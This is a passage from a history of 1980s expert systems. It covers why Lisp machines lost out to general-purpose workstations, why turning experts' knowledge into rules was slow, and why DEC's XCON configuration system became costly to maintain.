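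The usual estimate of about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world by 1988 comes from Harvey Newquist, who wrote an annual report on the AI industry. He commented that there might be more Lisp machines than experienced Lisp programmers. His estimate is hard to check. Phillips says that Symbolics built 1,000 to 2,000 of the 3600, but this is probably too low for the whole family of models. The company's product income for the three years above would pay for about 2,400 machines even at $100,000 each, though some of that money came from software and accessories.

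### How ordinary workstations caught up

A company that designs its own processor has to recover the cost from the machines it sells. If the design costs $20 million, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each machine when the company sells 2,000 of them, but only $200 when it sells 100,000. Sun Microsystems and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to all kinds of engineers and scientists, and their early models used standard processors from Motorola, which had many other customers. Phillips notes that the makers of general-purpose chips also had much larger research budgets. The Lisp machine companies could keep customers for a while by cutting prices, but this reduced the income they needed to develop the next model.

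Symbolics raised its costs by designing almost everything itself, even its monitors. Its investors forced it to cut or delay work on a single-chip processor that would have made its machines cheaper, and the chip came out about two years late. Brian Sear, its president, wanted to follow Sun and sell the software separately from the hardware, but Noftsker wanted to concentrate on high-end machines. Both men left in 1988, and Symbolics did not switch completely to selling software until 1993.

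Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics's academic culture, in which researchers followed their own interests and nobody paid much attention to cost. This probably made the fall steeper, but it cannot be the main explanation, because Texas Instruments and Xerox, both large, established companies, failed in the same market. Knight thought Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better managers.

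Meanwhile, ordinary workstations were acquiring the features that had made Lisp machines special. New standard processors had 32-bit addresses, which removed the old memory limit, and each user had a whole machine. Type checks and garbage collection still took time, but better compilers reduced it. For example, if a programmer declares that a variable will always hold a whole number, the compiler can leave out the check. At Stanford, Steenkiste and Hennessy moved a Lisp compiler to a processor with a deliberately simple instruction set, measured how Lisp programs behaved on it, and published the results in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*.

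Switching also became easier. Fritz Kunze of the software company Franz recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that DARPA brought the Lisp vendors together to agree on a standard version of the language, Common Lisp. A standard program could run on a Symbolics machine or on a Sun. Franz and its rival Lucid, founded in 1984, both wrote versions of Common Lisp for ordinary workstations. Kunze said that workstation makers would give him a machine and pay him to get Lisp running on it, and that he charged whatever he needed to meet the payroll, which might be $100,000.

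### Price and speed compared

In 1988 a machine in the Symbolics 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000, according to Graylin and colleagues. Sun's machines started at $14,000 and ran Lisp well enough for development. Knight remembered a smaller price gap, about two to one, and considered the Symbolics a much better machine.

The most detailed evidence on speed is *Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal GigaMos Systems file from about December 1987. GigaMos had bought what was left of LMI and was developing a new Lisp machine, so it had no reason to exaggerate Sun's speed. The test programs come from Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of LISP Systems*. He collected them at Stanford between 1981 and 1984, before he co-founded Lucid. The table gives times in seconds for five of these programs. The Symbolics figures are for a 3600 with an optional unit that made it faster.

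| Test | Symbolics 3600 | TI Explorer II | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated function calls (TAK) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Theorem proving (BOYER) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Pattern matching (BROWSE) | 21.4 | 12.6 | 22.1 | 5.1 |
| Building and following a network (TRAVERSE) | 35.3 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 6.5 |
| Decimal arithmetic (FFT) | 3.9 | no figure | 69.5 | no figure |

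The Sun 3 was usually somewhat faster than the Symbolics, though it took 18 times as long on decimal arithmetic. The newer Sun 4 was roughly three to five times as fast as the Symbolics on the four tests with Sun 4 results.

This comparison favours Sun in two ways. The 3600 was a four-year-old design, and the chip that Symbolics released in 1988 ran two to six times as fast. GigaMos noted that the Sun programs contained full declarations, which let the compiler omit the type checks that the Lisp machines performed. Without the declarations, it expected the Suns to take several times as long as the Explorer II. Lisp machines therefore probably still had an advantage for experimental programming, where code changes too often for programmers to declare everything. Customers who only wanted to run a finished expert system needed this advantage much less.

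The file gives no prices, and the Sun 4/260 cost far more than Sun's $14,000 entry model, so these figures do not give a single price-performance ratio, but the trend is clear. Until the mid-1980s, Suns were not good enough to replace Lisp machines. By the end of 1987, the Sun 4 ran the TAK test about five times as fast as the 3600. *Description of Benchmarks*, a later set of notes on Lisp tests, reports that the Sun Ultra 1, a workstation of the mid-1990s, ran TAK about 65 times as fast as the 3600. By 1999, an ordinary DEC computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of Symbolics' own chips.

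### Was this a failure of expert systems?

Lisp machines would probably have disappeared even if expert systems had been a complete success, because customers would still have preferred to run them on cheaper computers. Workstations from Sun, Hewlett-Packard and IBM displaced the Lisp machines, and later came under the same pressure from computers with standard Intel processors. That didn't mean the engineering programs people ran on those workstations were useless.

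Some expert systems outlived the hardware. In 1987 Palladian was charging $136,000 for a copy of its factory-planning program. It sold the product to Carnegie Group that year, and by 1990 Carnegie Group had a PC version that cost $4,000. Other vendors moved their shells to ordinary computers, and Harmon estimated that their combined income was still rising in 1989, when Symbolics had been shrinking for more than two years.

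But cheap Lisp did not set off a new boom, so expensive hardware cannot have been the only obstacle. Lucid had agreements with most of the large workstation makers and $15 million in venture capital, yet its revenue never exceeded $5 million a year. Phillips reports that its technology was never the problem. The workstation makers saw that the market for Lisp was not growing enough and lost interest. Lucid released a product for C and C++ programmers in 1992, ran short of cash and had to sell its assets. Palladian moved its financial adviser from Symbolics machines to cheaper Apollo workstations in March 1987 but still closed two years later.

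A low price was also not enough to sell a specialised machine. Xerox's models cost about as much as a Sun. A company called Applied Expert Systems used them for a program that gave financial-planning advice, but potential customers did not want to install special hardware. Many financial planners did not use computers at all, and some feared the program would take their jobs.

Demand for Lisp machines also depended partly on enthusiasm for AI. Phillips writes that Symbolics sold many machines to companies that did not know what to do with them. Other buyers were researchers funded by the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, which paid for much work on expert systems. As this funding declined and those companies stopped buying, Symbolics would have lost sales even without competition from Sun. The available figures do not show how much of its decline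 came from cheaper rivals rather than weaker interest in AI. The collapse of the hardware market is therefore poor evidence that expert systems did not work, but it does not show that they were thriving either.

The collapse of the Lisp machine market hurt AI companies. Investors had put about $40 million into LMI and more than $70 million into Symbolics, and in the early 1990s most financiers avoided anything called artificial intelligence. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, had co-founded a scheduling company called Ascent Technology in 1986. It took no venture capital, and Phillips suggests that Winston's connection with the laboratory may have put investors off. Ascent's first product was a system that assigned aircraft to gates for Continental Airlines. Only a small part of it was an expert system, and most of the work was connecting it to the airline's other software.

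## Why was it so hard to turn an expert's knowledge into rules?

The slowest part of building an expert system was working out what the rules should be, and cheaper computers did not speed it up. In 1987 Feigenbaum interviewed the head of Fujitsu Laboratories in Japan, a friend and longtime AI advocate he called Sato-san. Feigenbaum asked what message to take back to the United States about Fujitsu's experience with expert systems. "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge," Sato replied, as Feigenbaum recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting.

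This is a single remark, retold 31 years later. But Sato was an enthusiast with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and Feigenbaum was repeating an unwelcome judgment of his own approach. "Too hard" cannot have meant impossible. Burt Grad, the session's moderator, immediately objected that companies such as Schlumberger, which works in oil exploration, had built such systems themselves.

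Feigenbaum had seen the difficulty ten years before that interview. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), a paper for the main international AI conference, he named the important problems in designing these programs as acquiring knowledge, representing it, and using it to construct and explain a line of reasoning. Inference engines handled the reasoning, and if-then rules were a workable way to represent much of the knowledge. Acquiring it remained slow and expensive. Researchers came to call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because a system could do no more than people had managed to write into it by hand. Gaines's *Knowledge Acquisition: Past, Present and Future* marked the fiftieth conference on the subject in about 25 years.

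### One rule, from interview to test

A group at the University of Illinois built PLANT/ds, an expert system for diagnosing soybean diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains several of its rules, including the one for downy mildew, a leaf disease. The interviews below are invented, but they lead to a rule close to the real one.

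A knowledge engineer asks a plant pathologist how she recognises downy mildew. She says she looks for leaf spots without yellow halos, mildew on the underside of the leaves, and mouldy seeds. The engineer drafts a rule: if all three signs are present, then the disease is downy mildew.

The engineer then tries the rule on an old case, a plant from July that the pathologist had diagnosed as downy mildew. The program fails to reach that diagnosis. He checks the rules it tried and finds that this one failed on its last condition because the seeds were normal. He takes the case back to the pathologist, who tells him that the seeds matter only if the disease appears in September or October. She had always known this, but it had not occurred to her to mention it.

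The engineer adds the months to the rule and runs the old cases again. Now the rule fails on another plant. The pathologist had also said that leaves tend to drop early, so the engineer had made early leaf loss a condition, but this plant had kept its leaves. The pathologist explains that early leaf loss supports the diagnosis, but its absence does not rule out the disease.

An ordinary if-then rule can't express that remark, so the engineer has to change the rule language as well as the rule. Michalski and colleagues added one construct for conditions that apply only in certain circumstances, such as the one about mouldy seeds, and another that divides conditions into important and confirming ones. In their experiments, the important conditions contributed 80 per cent of the score and the confirming ones 20 per cent.

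The pathologists had not supplied a formula for combining the signs, so the group chose one, but it did not fully match what the pathologists had said. They had said that a plant lacking any of the important signs probably does not have downy mildew. In one worked example, the mildew is on the upper surface of the leaves instead of the underside. The other important conditions all hold, so their average is still 0.86, and one of the two confirming signs is present, which gives 0.5. The total is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79, which is high enough for PLANT/ds to give advice, since its threshold was 0.65.

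The rule for powdery mildew scores at least 0.9 on the same plant, so the program would still prefer the better diagnosis. But it also listed alternatives that scored nearly as well as the best, and downy mildew could have been among them. To fix this, the engineer would have to consult the pathologists again or choose another formula, and then retest all the old cases.

### How long would 1,000 rules take?

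*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods used to build these systems, criticized builders for documenting their methods poorly. Partly for that reason, there are few measurements of how fast they wrote rules. If an engineer and an expert could finish three rules a day, a knowledge base of 1,000 rules would take them about 333 working days, or a year and a half.

Writing the rules for XCON, the system that completed computer orders for DEC, took many person-years. Bobrow and colleagues report that its prototype had roughly 750 rules when it was ready for testing in early 1980. By 1986 it had about 3,500, after DEC and its partners at Carnegie Mellon had put in more than 50 further person-years. Bobrow and colleagues say 2,500 rules were added, though their totals imply up to 2,800. The project therefore gained at most 50 to 56 rules per person-year, or about one per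 person per week. At that rate, 1,000 rules would take 18 to 20 person-years.

The 50 person-years covered everything needed to turn the prototype into a product, presumably including a rewrite of the underlying rule language to make it faster. The figure of a week per rule is therefore best read as all the work behind a finished rule in a large commercial system, including testing and revision, and not just the time spent writing it. A small system for a few users would have taken less work.

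Revision was a large part of the work. Of the 2,500 added rules, about 1,200 refined knowledge that the prototype already had, and these alone outnumbered the prototype's original rules. The rest dealt with new types of computer or new tasks such as laying out cables. Some people at DEC had expected an "instant expert", and the company nearly cancelled the project three times because the prototype kept making mistakes. The expense continued after the system went into use, since the rules still had to change with the products.

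### What experts leave out

The pathologist in the example could explain the role of the seeds as soon as a case reminded her of it. An engineer can collect this kind of knowledge, but only slowly, because each piece requires finding a case that brings it out. Other knowledge is harder to collect. A doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill and name a few of the signs, without knowing how much each one influenced her. She therefore can't give the engineer a rule, even though she can judge the next patient just as well.

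Even when experts can put their knowledge into words, the words may be too vague for a program. A pathologist might say that a disease called bacterial pustule is most likely in August, less likely in July or September, and even less likely in June. Michalski and colleagues show how to turn this into numbers by assigning 1 to August, 0.8 to July and September, 0.6 to June and 0.2 to the rest of the year. The expert provides only the order of these numbers, so their exact sizes are guesses, like the weights that MYCIN's physicians attached to their rules.

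An expert who cannot describe her own reasoning will usually still offer an explanation. She may describe the method she learned as a student, or the one she thinks she should follow. *First generation expert systems* warns that builders tended to overvalue both textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. The flaws in rules from these sources are hard to notice because the rules sound right and work on typical cases. They fail on unusual cases, where an experienced person would depart from the textbook and where people most want an expert.

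Some knowledge could be turned into rules without interviewing an expert. Harmon recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that some of the old vendors later sold tools for "business rules", mostly to banks and government agencies, which wanted to turn their existing manuals and procedures into rules that a computer could enforce. He called this "a very easy kind of knowledge to capture" compared with the rules of thumb in an expert's head. It could still be a lot of work, since he had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had 300 people working on its rules, but the people writing such rules could look up what each one was supposed to be.

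### Disagreements and exceptions

A project that relied on one expert would inherit that person's gaps and habits. Bringing in more experts helped but created other problems. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, a system that Xerox began in 1984 to help engineers design the mechanisms that move paper through copiers. The team first studied how a group of experts worked and found that no one person had all the relevant knowledge. Some specialised in rollers, others in belts or vacuum transport, and some knew about materials or paper jams. Some engineers could produce a plausible design but could not work out whether it would meet the requirements, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs.

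The team therefore worked with two experts throughout, one in design and one in analysis and simulation. This division was sensible because their knowledge was complementary. Disagreement between experts on the same question is harder to handle. The eight specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis disagreed even though they all had the same case summaries. A knowledge engineer who had interviewed them would have had to choose between them, average their views or write several sets of rules. None of these options would have been neutral, and the engineer usually knew less about the subject than any of the experts.

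Exceptions added further work. One of Pride's rules concerned two rollers that grip the paper between them, a driver and an idler. If the idler was wider than 50 millimetres, it had to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the driver. When a design broke this rule, the program could suggest a wider idler, but rollers of that size might not be available, or a wider one might rub against another part. The program could suggest a narrower driver instead, though that might break another rule. An engineer deals with such complications as they come up, but the builders of an expert system had to anticipate them or accept that the program would sometimes give bad advice.

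Pride's builders assumed that some knowledge would always be missing, so they built the program as an assistant for designers. When it ran out of suggestions, it asked the engineer what to do. This made the gaps less dangerous, but the customer still needed an engineer.

### Starting again in each new field

MYCIN's engine could be reused in other fields, but its rules about infections were useless for diagnosing soybean diseases. Most software companies can spend heavily on a product once and then sell copies to many customers. With expert systems, each customer in a new field had to pay for new interviews with experts and a new set of rules.

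Peter Hart's company Syntelligence sold expert systems to risk managers, and its staff built up a good deal of knowledge over the years. Hansen Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum who asked Hart what happened to this knowledge after the company was sold, says that it disappeared into the buyer and that graduate students never learned it, so others in the field have had to reinvent much of it.

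Skilled knowledge engineers were also scarce. Haigh suggested at the same meeting that the pioneers had been "building software designed by geniuses to be used by geniuses". Feigenbaum or Hart could do remarkable things with a shell, but few people had their skill, and customers did not acquire it by buying the software. If Haigh is right, the early successes gave a misleading idea of the cost because they were the work of exceptional people, who often had cooperative experts and years of research funding.

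### Better tools and better interviews

One response was to let experts correct the rules themselves. In the late 1970s Randall Davis of Stanford wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that worked with MYCIN. When a physician disagreed with MYCIN's conclusion, TEIRESIAS took him back through the rules behind it until he found the one that was wrong or missing. He could then type in a new rule. If most existing rules on the same topic included a condition that the new one lacked, TEIRESIAS prompted him to check whether he had forgotten it.

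This automated much of the engineer's search for errors, and it could catch some omissions. But it needed a working set of rules for comparison, so it was much more useful for improving a knowledge base than for starting one. It also could not determine whether an unusual rule was a mistake or a real exception, which only the expert knew.

At the Computer History Museum meeting, Lenat said that companies should first have used expert systems to build "power tools" for extracting knowledge, as Davis had begun to do, instead of rushing to sell systems to customers. Reid Smith, who had worked on such systems at Schlumberger, suggested that the available tools had not helped much with the main problem, because most of the work was in getting the knowledge into the system. Feigenbaum agreed that the vendors had been "selling reasoning, not answers". Smith was talking about the tools that companies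 actually sold, so his point does not refute Lenat's, but nobody has shown that the better tools Lenat had in mind would have been good enough.

Other researchers tried to improve the interviews. In a structured interview, the engineer asks the same prepared questions about every case, or records what the expert says as she solves a real problem. The engineer can then compare what she does with how she says she does it, which is a good way to spot textbook answers. But going through the recordings takes time, and an expert may not put her most practised judgements into words even while she is making them.

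In the repertory grid, a technique from psychology, the engineer names three items and asks the expert how two of them are alike but differ from the third. Given the plant diseases downy mildew, powdery mildew and purple seed stain, a pathologist might answer that the first two produce mildew on the leaves. The engineer records this as a feature, asks her to rate every other disease on it, and then picks another three. If two diseases get the same ratings, he asks what distinguishes them. For the two mildews, she might mention which side of the leaf the mildew grows on.

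Asking experts to compare items works well because people often find it easier to compare things than to define them. Their comparisons produce a table of items and features, from which a program can suggest rules. The method suits problems in which the expert chooses from a known list, such as diagnosing a disease. It helps much less with a task like designing a paper path, where the expert has to create something in steps and each decision changes the next one.

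Researchers at the University of Amsterdam, with support from the ESPRIT programme, developed a method called KADS to deal with this difficulty. The engineer modelled the steps of the expert's reasoning before deciding how to program them, and could start from an outline for that type of task. An outline for diagnosis might include noting a complaint, listing possible causes, choosing a test to separate them, and dropping the causes that the result excludes. An engineer with this outline knows what to ask about, even in an unfamiliar field.

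*First generation expert systems* considered it an important advance to model expertise separately from the program, but concluded that no project had yet produced a complete and sound method, and that no single technique was best for every field, expert or engineer. KADS could save people from working out the general form of diagnosis every time, but it did not specify which symptoms pointed to which soybean disease, and most of the rules had to come from elsewhere.

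In doctoral research published as a book in 1989, Tom Gruber tried to capture the steps experts follow by watching them work. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on his website, explains that his program followed an expert through a task and then asked for the reasons behind the decisions. In one experiment, it questioned a cardiac surgeon about a patient with signs of heart disease, to learn the surgeon's strategy for deciding which tests and treatments to use, and in what order, to keep the risk low. But the program needed a good deal of medical knowledge before it could present the case and interpret the answers, so somebody had to do ordinary knowledge engineering first. Gruber's page still describes learning this kind of strategy directly from experts as an unsolved problem.

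### Learning the rules from cases

The most radical remedy was to stop asking experts for rules and instead have a program work out rules from examples of their decisions. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared the two approaches on the diagnosis of soybean diseases. The rules learned by the program performed better than the rules built from what experts told them.

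Michalski's learning method, AQ, starts with one case of a disease and searches for a general description that covers it and as many similar cases as possible, but no case of the other diseases. If some cases of the disease remain uncovered, the program picks one and searches for another description. The finished rule joins these descriptions with "or".

The later PLANT/ds system contained a learned rule for purple seed stain with two such descriptions. One required purple, abnormal seeds of normal size and several other signs, including normal plant height and minor damage. The other required only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. A pathologist would probably not explain the disease this way, since normal height is hardly a symptom, but such details can help distinguish diseases in a particular collection of cases.

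The 1980 experiment covered 15 diseases and described each plant by 35 features, according to Mooney (1990), a note by a researcher who reused the data. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), which describes a public version of the data, cites the 1980 paper as its source and mentions a later project that used 290 cases for training and 340 for testing, so the original experiment probably used several hundred cases. The public files are an imperfect guide to that experiment, because *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), an email from another researcher, discusses differences between the 1980 paper and two later versions of the data.

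In the PLANT/ds work, the program learned from examples that plant pathologists had diagnosed, so its rules were based on the experts' own decisions. The result therefore does not mean that the program had more knowledge of soybeans than the experts did. If the 1980 cases came about in the same way, the experiment compared experts' decisions with their accounts of how they made them, and the decisions were the better source of rules. This strongly supports the idea that interviews miss much of what experts know.

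This was only one experiment, and soybean diseases were a favourable subject because the program had hundreds of cases, a fixed list of possible answers and features that people had already chosen. *Large Soybean Database* cites a 1988 paper on why these data are "highly predictable", and the project with 290 training cases reached 97.1 per cent accuracy with a different learning method. The outcome also depended on how well the engineers had translated the experts' statements into rules. The downy mildew example shows that a rule can poorly represent what a pathologist said, so some of the difference may have come from the translation rather than the experts.

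Learning from cases also left a lot of work for people. For PLANT/ds, Michalski and colleagues had to choose 41 features that distinguished 17 diseases and that a grower could report without special training or a microscope. They had to decide which values each feature could take, and tell the program that questions about leaf spots don't apply when the leaves are normal. If they had left out an important feature, the program could not have discovered it.

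A related method, Ross Quinlan's ID3, builds a tree of questions. At each point it chooses the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the answer. Suppose there are eight plants, four with purple seed stain and four with downy mildew. Uncertainty is highest when the two are equally common, and by the usual measure it is then 1 bit. Suppose three of the plants with purple seed stain have purple seeds, and the other five plants do not. The group of three has no uncertainty left. The group of five, with one case of purple seed stain and four of downy mildew, has 0.72 bits, so the average over all eight plants is 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45 bits. If dividing the plants by month gives two groups of four, each split three to one, the average is 0.81 bits. The program therefore uses the question about seeds first, then looks for a question to divide the remaining five plants.

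Customers could soon buy software that learned rules from cases. *Machine Learning*, an online text, mentions ExpertEase, 1st-Class and the popular shell VP-Expert in connection with ID3. With a good collection of cases, these programs could produce a set of rules much faster than a series of interviews could. But the early methods were designed to fit every case perfectly, so if someone had recorded the wrong diagnosis for a plant, the program might produce a rule to fit the error.

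Many companies that wanted an expert system had no such collection of recorded cases. Their experts had seen the cases but had not recorded them in a consistent form, or the task, such as design, had no fixed list of answers. Learning from data later succeeded on a much larger scale, but in the 1980s it was least useful for the rare problems on which an expert's advice was most valuable. The public soybean data contain 19 diseases, but researchers generally left out the last four because there were too few examples of them, so getting rules for those four would have required interviewing a pathologist.

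## Why did systems that worked become costly to keep?

An expert system kept costing money after it was built because people had to correct and update its rules. The best-documented case is XCON, DEC's program for completing computer orders. XCON worked well and DEC claimed very large savings from it, but the program became harder and harder to change.

### What XCON did

DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for a VAX-11/780, the first model XCON handled, had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Someone had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing and decide where each one went. DEC tried and failed three times to write a conventional program for this. Bobrow and colleagues say the attempts failed partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of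 such a program affected one another, and hard to change the program as people learned more about the task.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not Drew McDermott, who gave the warning of 1984) took on the problem in December 1978. His program, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON, read an order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) counts 772 rules in an early version. Of these, 480 were about configuring computers, and the rest were general rules that the program needed to use them. One rule was roughly that if the program is assigning devices to controllers, a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, and two suitable controllers are free, then the program should connect the drive to both.

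At almost every step XCON had enough knowledge to choose the next one, so it rarely had to undo a decision. It applied about 1,050 rules to an average order, some of them more than once, and took two and a half minutes of computer time. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that XCON was widely credited with cutting months from delivery times, because it removed a long stage of review and testing. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

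### From 250 rules to 6,200

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, reports that he needed less than a person-year to make the program good enough for regular use. By the end of 1980, DEC had a group of 12 people looking after it. Five maintained and extended the rules, three collected data on components, three worked on how DEC's staff used the program, and one managed the group. A full year's work by this group would be more than ten times the effort of building the first version, though some of the group's work went into new features.

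| Date | Rules | Main changes since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | first prototype, for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | rules for complex orders |
| June 1980 | about 500 | complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | incomplete orders, customers' special requirements, floor layout, corrections |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | refinements, the PDP-11 family of computers, cable layout |
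| 1987 | 6,200 | no breakdown |

The 1986 figure comes from Bobrow and colleagues, and the 1987 figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The rule base probably did not grow by 2,700 rules in one year. The 1986 figure may have been out of date when it appeared, or the two sources may have counted different things.

Soloway and colleagues also report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, which is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. Many changes may have been tiny, but each could introduce an error. At the earlier rate of 50 to 56 finished rules per person-year, 3,100 changes a year would occupy 55 to 62 people, though editing a rule presumably took less time than creating one.

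Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. The number is close to that estimate, but partly by coincidence, because it covers other systems besides XCON. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), Barker and O'Connor look back on a decade of building several of these systems.

### How a correct rule can spoil an order

The program often found several rules whose conditions all held at once. If one rule matched all the same facts as another and at least one more, the program chose the more specific rule, on the assumption that someone had written it for that particular situation. Here are two invented rules:

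1. If the program is placing disk drives, and a drive has no place yet, then put it in the main cabinet.
2. If the program is choosing cables, and a drive is in the main cabinet, then add a short cable for it.

DEC's engineers then discover that one model of drive overheats in the main cabinet, so a maintainer adds a third rule:

3. If the program is placing disk drives, and a drive has no place yet, and there is an overheating notice for that model, then put it in the side cabinet.

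Suppose a customer orders this model. Before the change, the program would have put the drive in the main cabinet and added a short cable. Now rule 3 takes precedence over rule 1, and the drive goes in the side cabinet. Rule 2 no longer applies, so the program adds no cable. Rule 3 is correct and nobody has touched rule 2, but the customer's computer will arrive without the cable it needs. Somebody has to notice this and write a fourth rule for a longer cable.

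To be certain that a new rule is safe, a maintainer would have to check it against every existing rule. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When the set grows eightfold, from 772 rules to 6,200, the number of pairs grows about 65-fold, from 297,606 to about 19.2 million.

Most of these pairs can't affect each other in practice. McDermott grouped the rules by subtask, so a rule about placing drives has no effect while the program is choosing cables. If 6,200 rules fell into 100 equal groups and interacted only within their own group, there would be 189,100 pairs to consider, about 1 per cent of the total. McDermott also found that, among the 666 rules he included in his measurements, only three on average could come immediately after any given rule. That makes about 2,000 possible sequences of two rules, out of some 443,000.

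But this measurement covers only rules that fire consecutively. In the example, rule 3 disrupts a rule in a different subtask because the program still has the drive's location in its memory when it gets to the cables. An early decision can affect one made hundreds of steps later. Grouping the rules makes such interactions less common, but a maintainer who looks only at the group he is changing will miss those that remain.

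Accounts differ on how much trouble this caused at DEC. McDermott wrote in 1981 that he and his colleagues had added two unplanned features, with about 150 rules between them, and had changed almost none of the existing rules. In a comment on Software Memories, a reader called Jerry, who says he helped move XCON from research into use at DEC, remembers that the program would go into an endless loop whenever McDermott added new rules, and that finding the cause took hours. To control the loops, he says, the rules depended on a counter that forced them to run in a fixed order. If so, the program could no longer choose the best rule for each situation, which had been much of the appeal of using rules.

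This account is one person's memory, written many years later. But McDermott confirms one of its details, that parts of the early program were ordinary Lisp code instead of rules. The two accounts may also describe different stages of the work, since a new feature can fit in neatly after hours of debugging.

### Rewriting the rules

McDermott did not think people could keep adding rules indefinitely. In 1980 he and three colleagues rewrote the program in a newer version of its rule language, which took about four person-months, longer than they had expected. They reduced about 750 rules to 500 while adding some new abilities. They dropped about 150 of the old rules because they repeated others, fitted under a more general rule or did something easy in a complicated way. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit was unavoidable in this kind of work, but that it made the rules convoluted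 and hard to understand. He expected the program to need at least one more rewrite.

By 1987 DEC was rewriting XCON again. Soloway and colleagues describe the program's performance as satisfactory but say it was increasingly difficult to change. DEC had turned to rules partly because its conventional programs had also become difficult to change.

One reason is that the text of a rule often leaves out why its author wrote it that way. Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, studied MYCIN and found that the choice and order of a rule's conditions reflected design decisions that were not recorded anywhere else in the program. A rule might check that the patient is an adult before it asks about heavy drinking, just to spare the physician a needless question about a child. A newcomer could easily mistake the age check for a medical fact. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert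 Systems Maintainability* describes the same difficulty in large rule-based systems generally, where people struggle to understand and modify rules whose purpose nobody has clearly specified.

DEC's solution was a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". XCON's old rules had mixed knowledge about computers with instructions about what the program should do next. RIME separated the two by giving each rule a definite role in a decision. Some rules proposed possible actions, some eliminated unsuitable ones, some chose among those left, and others carried out the choice. In the cabinet example, the new rule about overheating would eliminate the main cabinet and do nothing else. A maintainer asking why a drive had ended up in the side cabinet would know where to find every rule that had influenced the decision.

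This should have made mistakes easier to trace, but there is little evidence that it saved DEC work. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so they could not report lower costs over several years. RIME also could not reduce the number of new products DEC released, each of which could require new rules. It would not have supplied the missing rule for a longer cable either.

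### Brittleness in XCON's first year

XCON's first year in use is an example of brittleness. In October and November 1979 DEC tested the program on its 50 most recent orders, and six experts spent an hour or more checking most of them. They found 12 mistakes. After McDermott and DEC's engineers fixed these, XCON configured all the orders correctly. People at DEC expected it to soon get at least 90 per cent of new orders right. But between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders it processed.

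The problem reports about XCON fell fairly evenly into five categories: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and misunderstandings by whoever filed the report. Wrong or missing rules therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the reports, or about 16 per cent of orders if each report concerned a different order. McDermott explained that the program had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Its success on the 50 test orders had not shown how it would perform on orders unlike them.

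The design also made gaps in the program's knowledge hard to detect. When no more rules applied to a subtask, the program moved on, whether it had done everything possible or was missing a necessary rule. McDermott had originally expected to need rules that recognised and corrected wrong configurations, but he left them out because a program with enough knowledge would make the right choice at every step. When XCON did not have enough knowledge, a person had to find the mistake in the diagrams. DEC gave this job to the employee who had previously configured the VAX-11/780 orders himself.

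Another failure arose because XCON lacked knowledge about the factory rather than about computers. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, as McDermott had intended. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the diagrams useless for those orders. The factory assembled whatever it could from the original order and asked the customer about the rest. Nobody had told McDermott about this practice, so XCON had no rules for it. McDermott and two colleagues at DEC added about 50 rules that made the program configure such orders a second time, without the parts that depended on missing ones.

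Constant correction made XCON more reliable. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it was configuring more than 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, give an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and a total of 80,000 orders by 1986. If that accuracy applied to all of them, XCON got 1,600 to 4,000 orders wrong, so it could never be left entirely unsupervised.

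### Why correct rules go out of date

A rule can become wrong when the facts behind it change. About 35 per cent of the rules that DEC added to the XCON prototype dealt with new types of computer. A medical program like MYCIN cannot recommend an antibiotic released after work on the program stopped, and it will keep recommending an old one after bacteria have become resistant to it. A program that gives tax advice needs new rules whenever the law changes.

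Senator lists the inability to learn among the main limitations of expert systems, because the world they deal with keeps changing. A physician can learn about a new drug from a journal or a colleague, but an expert system stayed the same until a knowledge engineer found out about the change, identified the rules it affected and edited them. If half of XCON's rules needed changing every year and DEC had stopped changing them, only about a quarter would have been up to date after two years. This is a worst case, since some changes were probably improvements and others affected the same rules repeatedly. But the program applied about a thousand rules to each order, so even a few outdated ones could cause errors in many orders.

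Ordinary software also goes out of date. Programmers have to change a payroll program when tax rates change, and nobody considers this a failure. XCON was harder to maintain because its rules covered so many products. McDermott's first version handled 420 components, and the PDP-11 family, which DEC added later, had more than ten times as many.

### Did the savings cover the upkeep?

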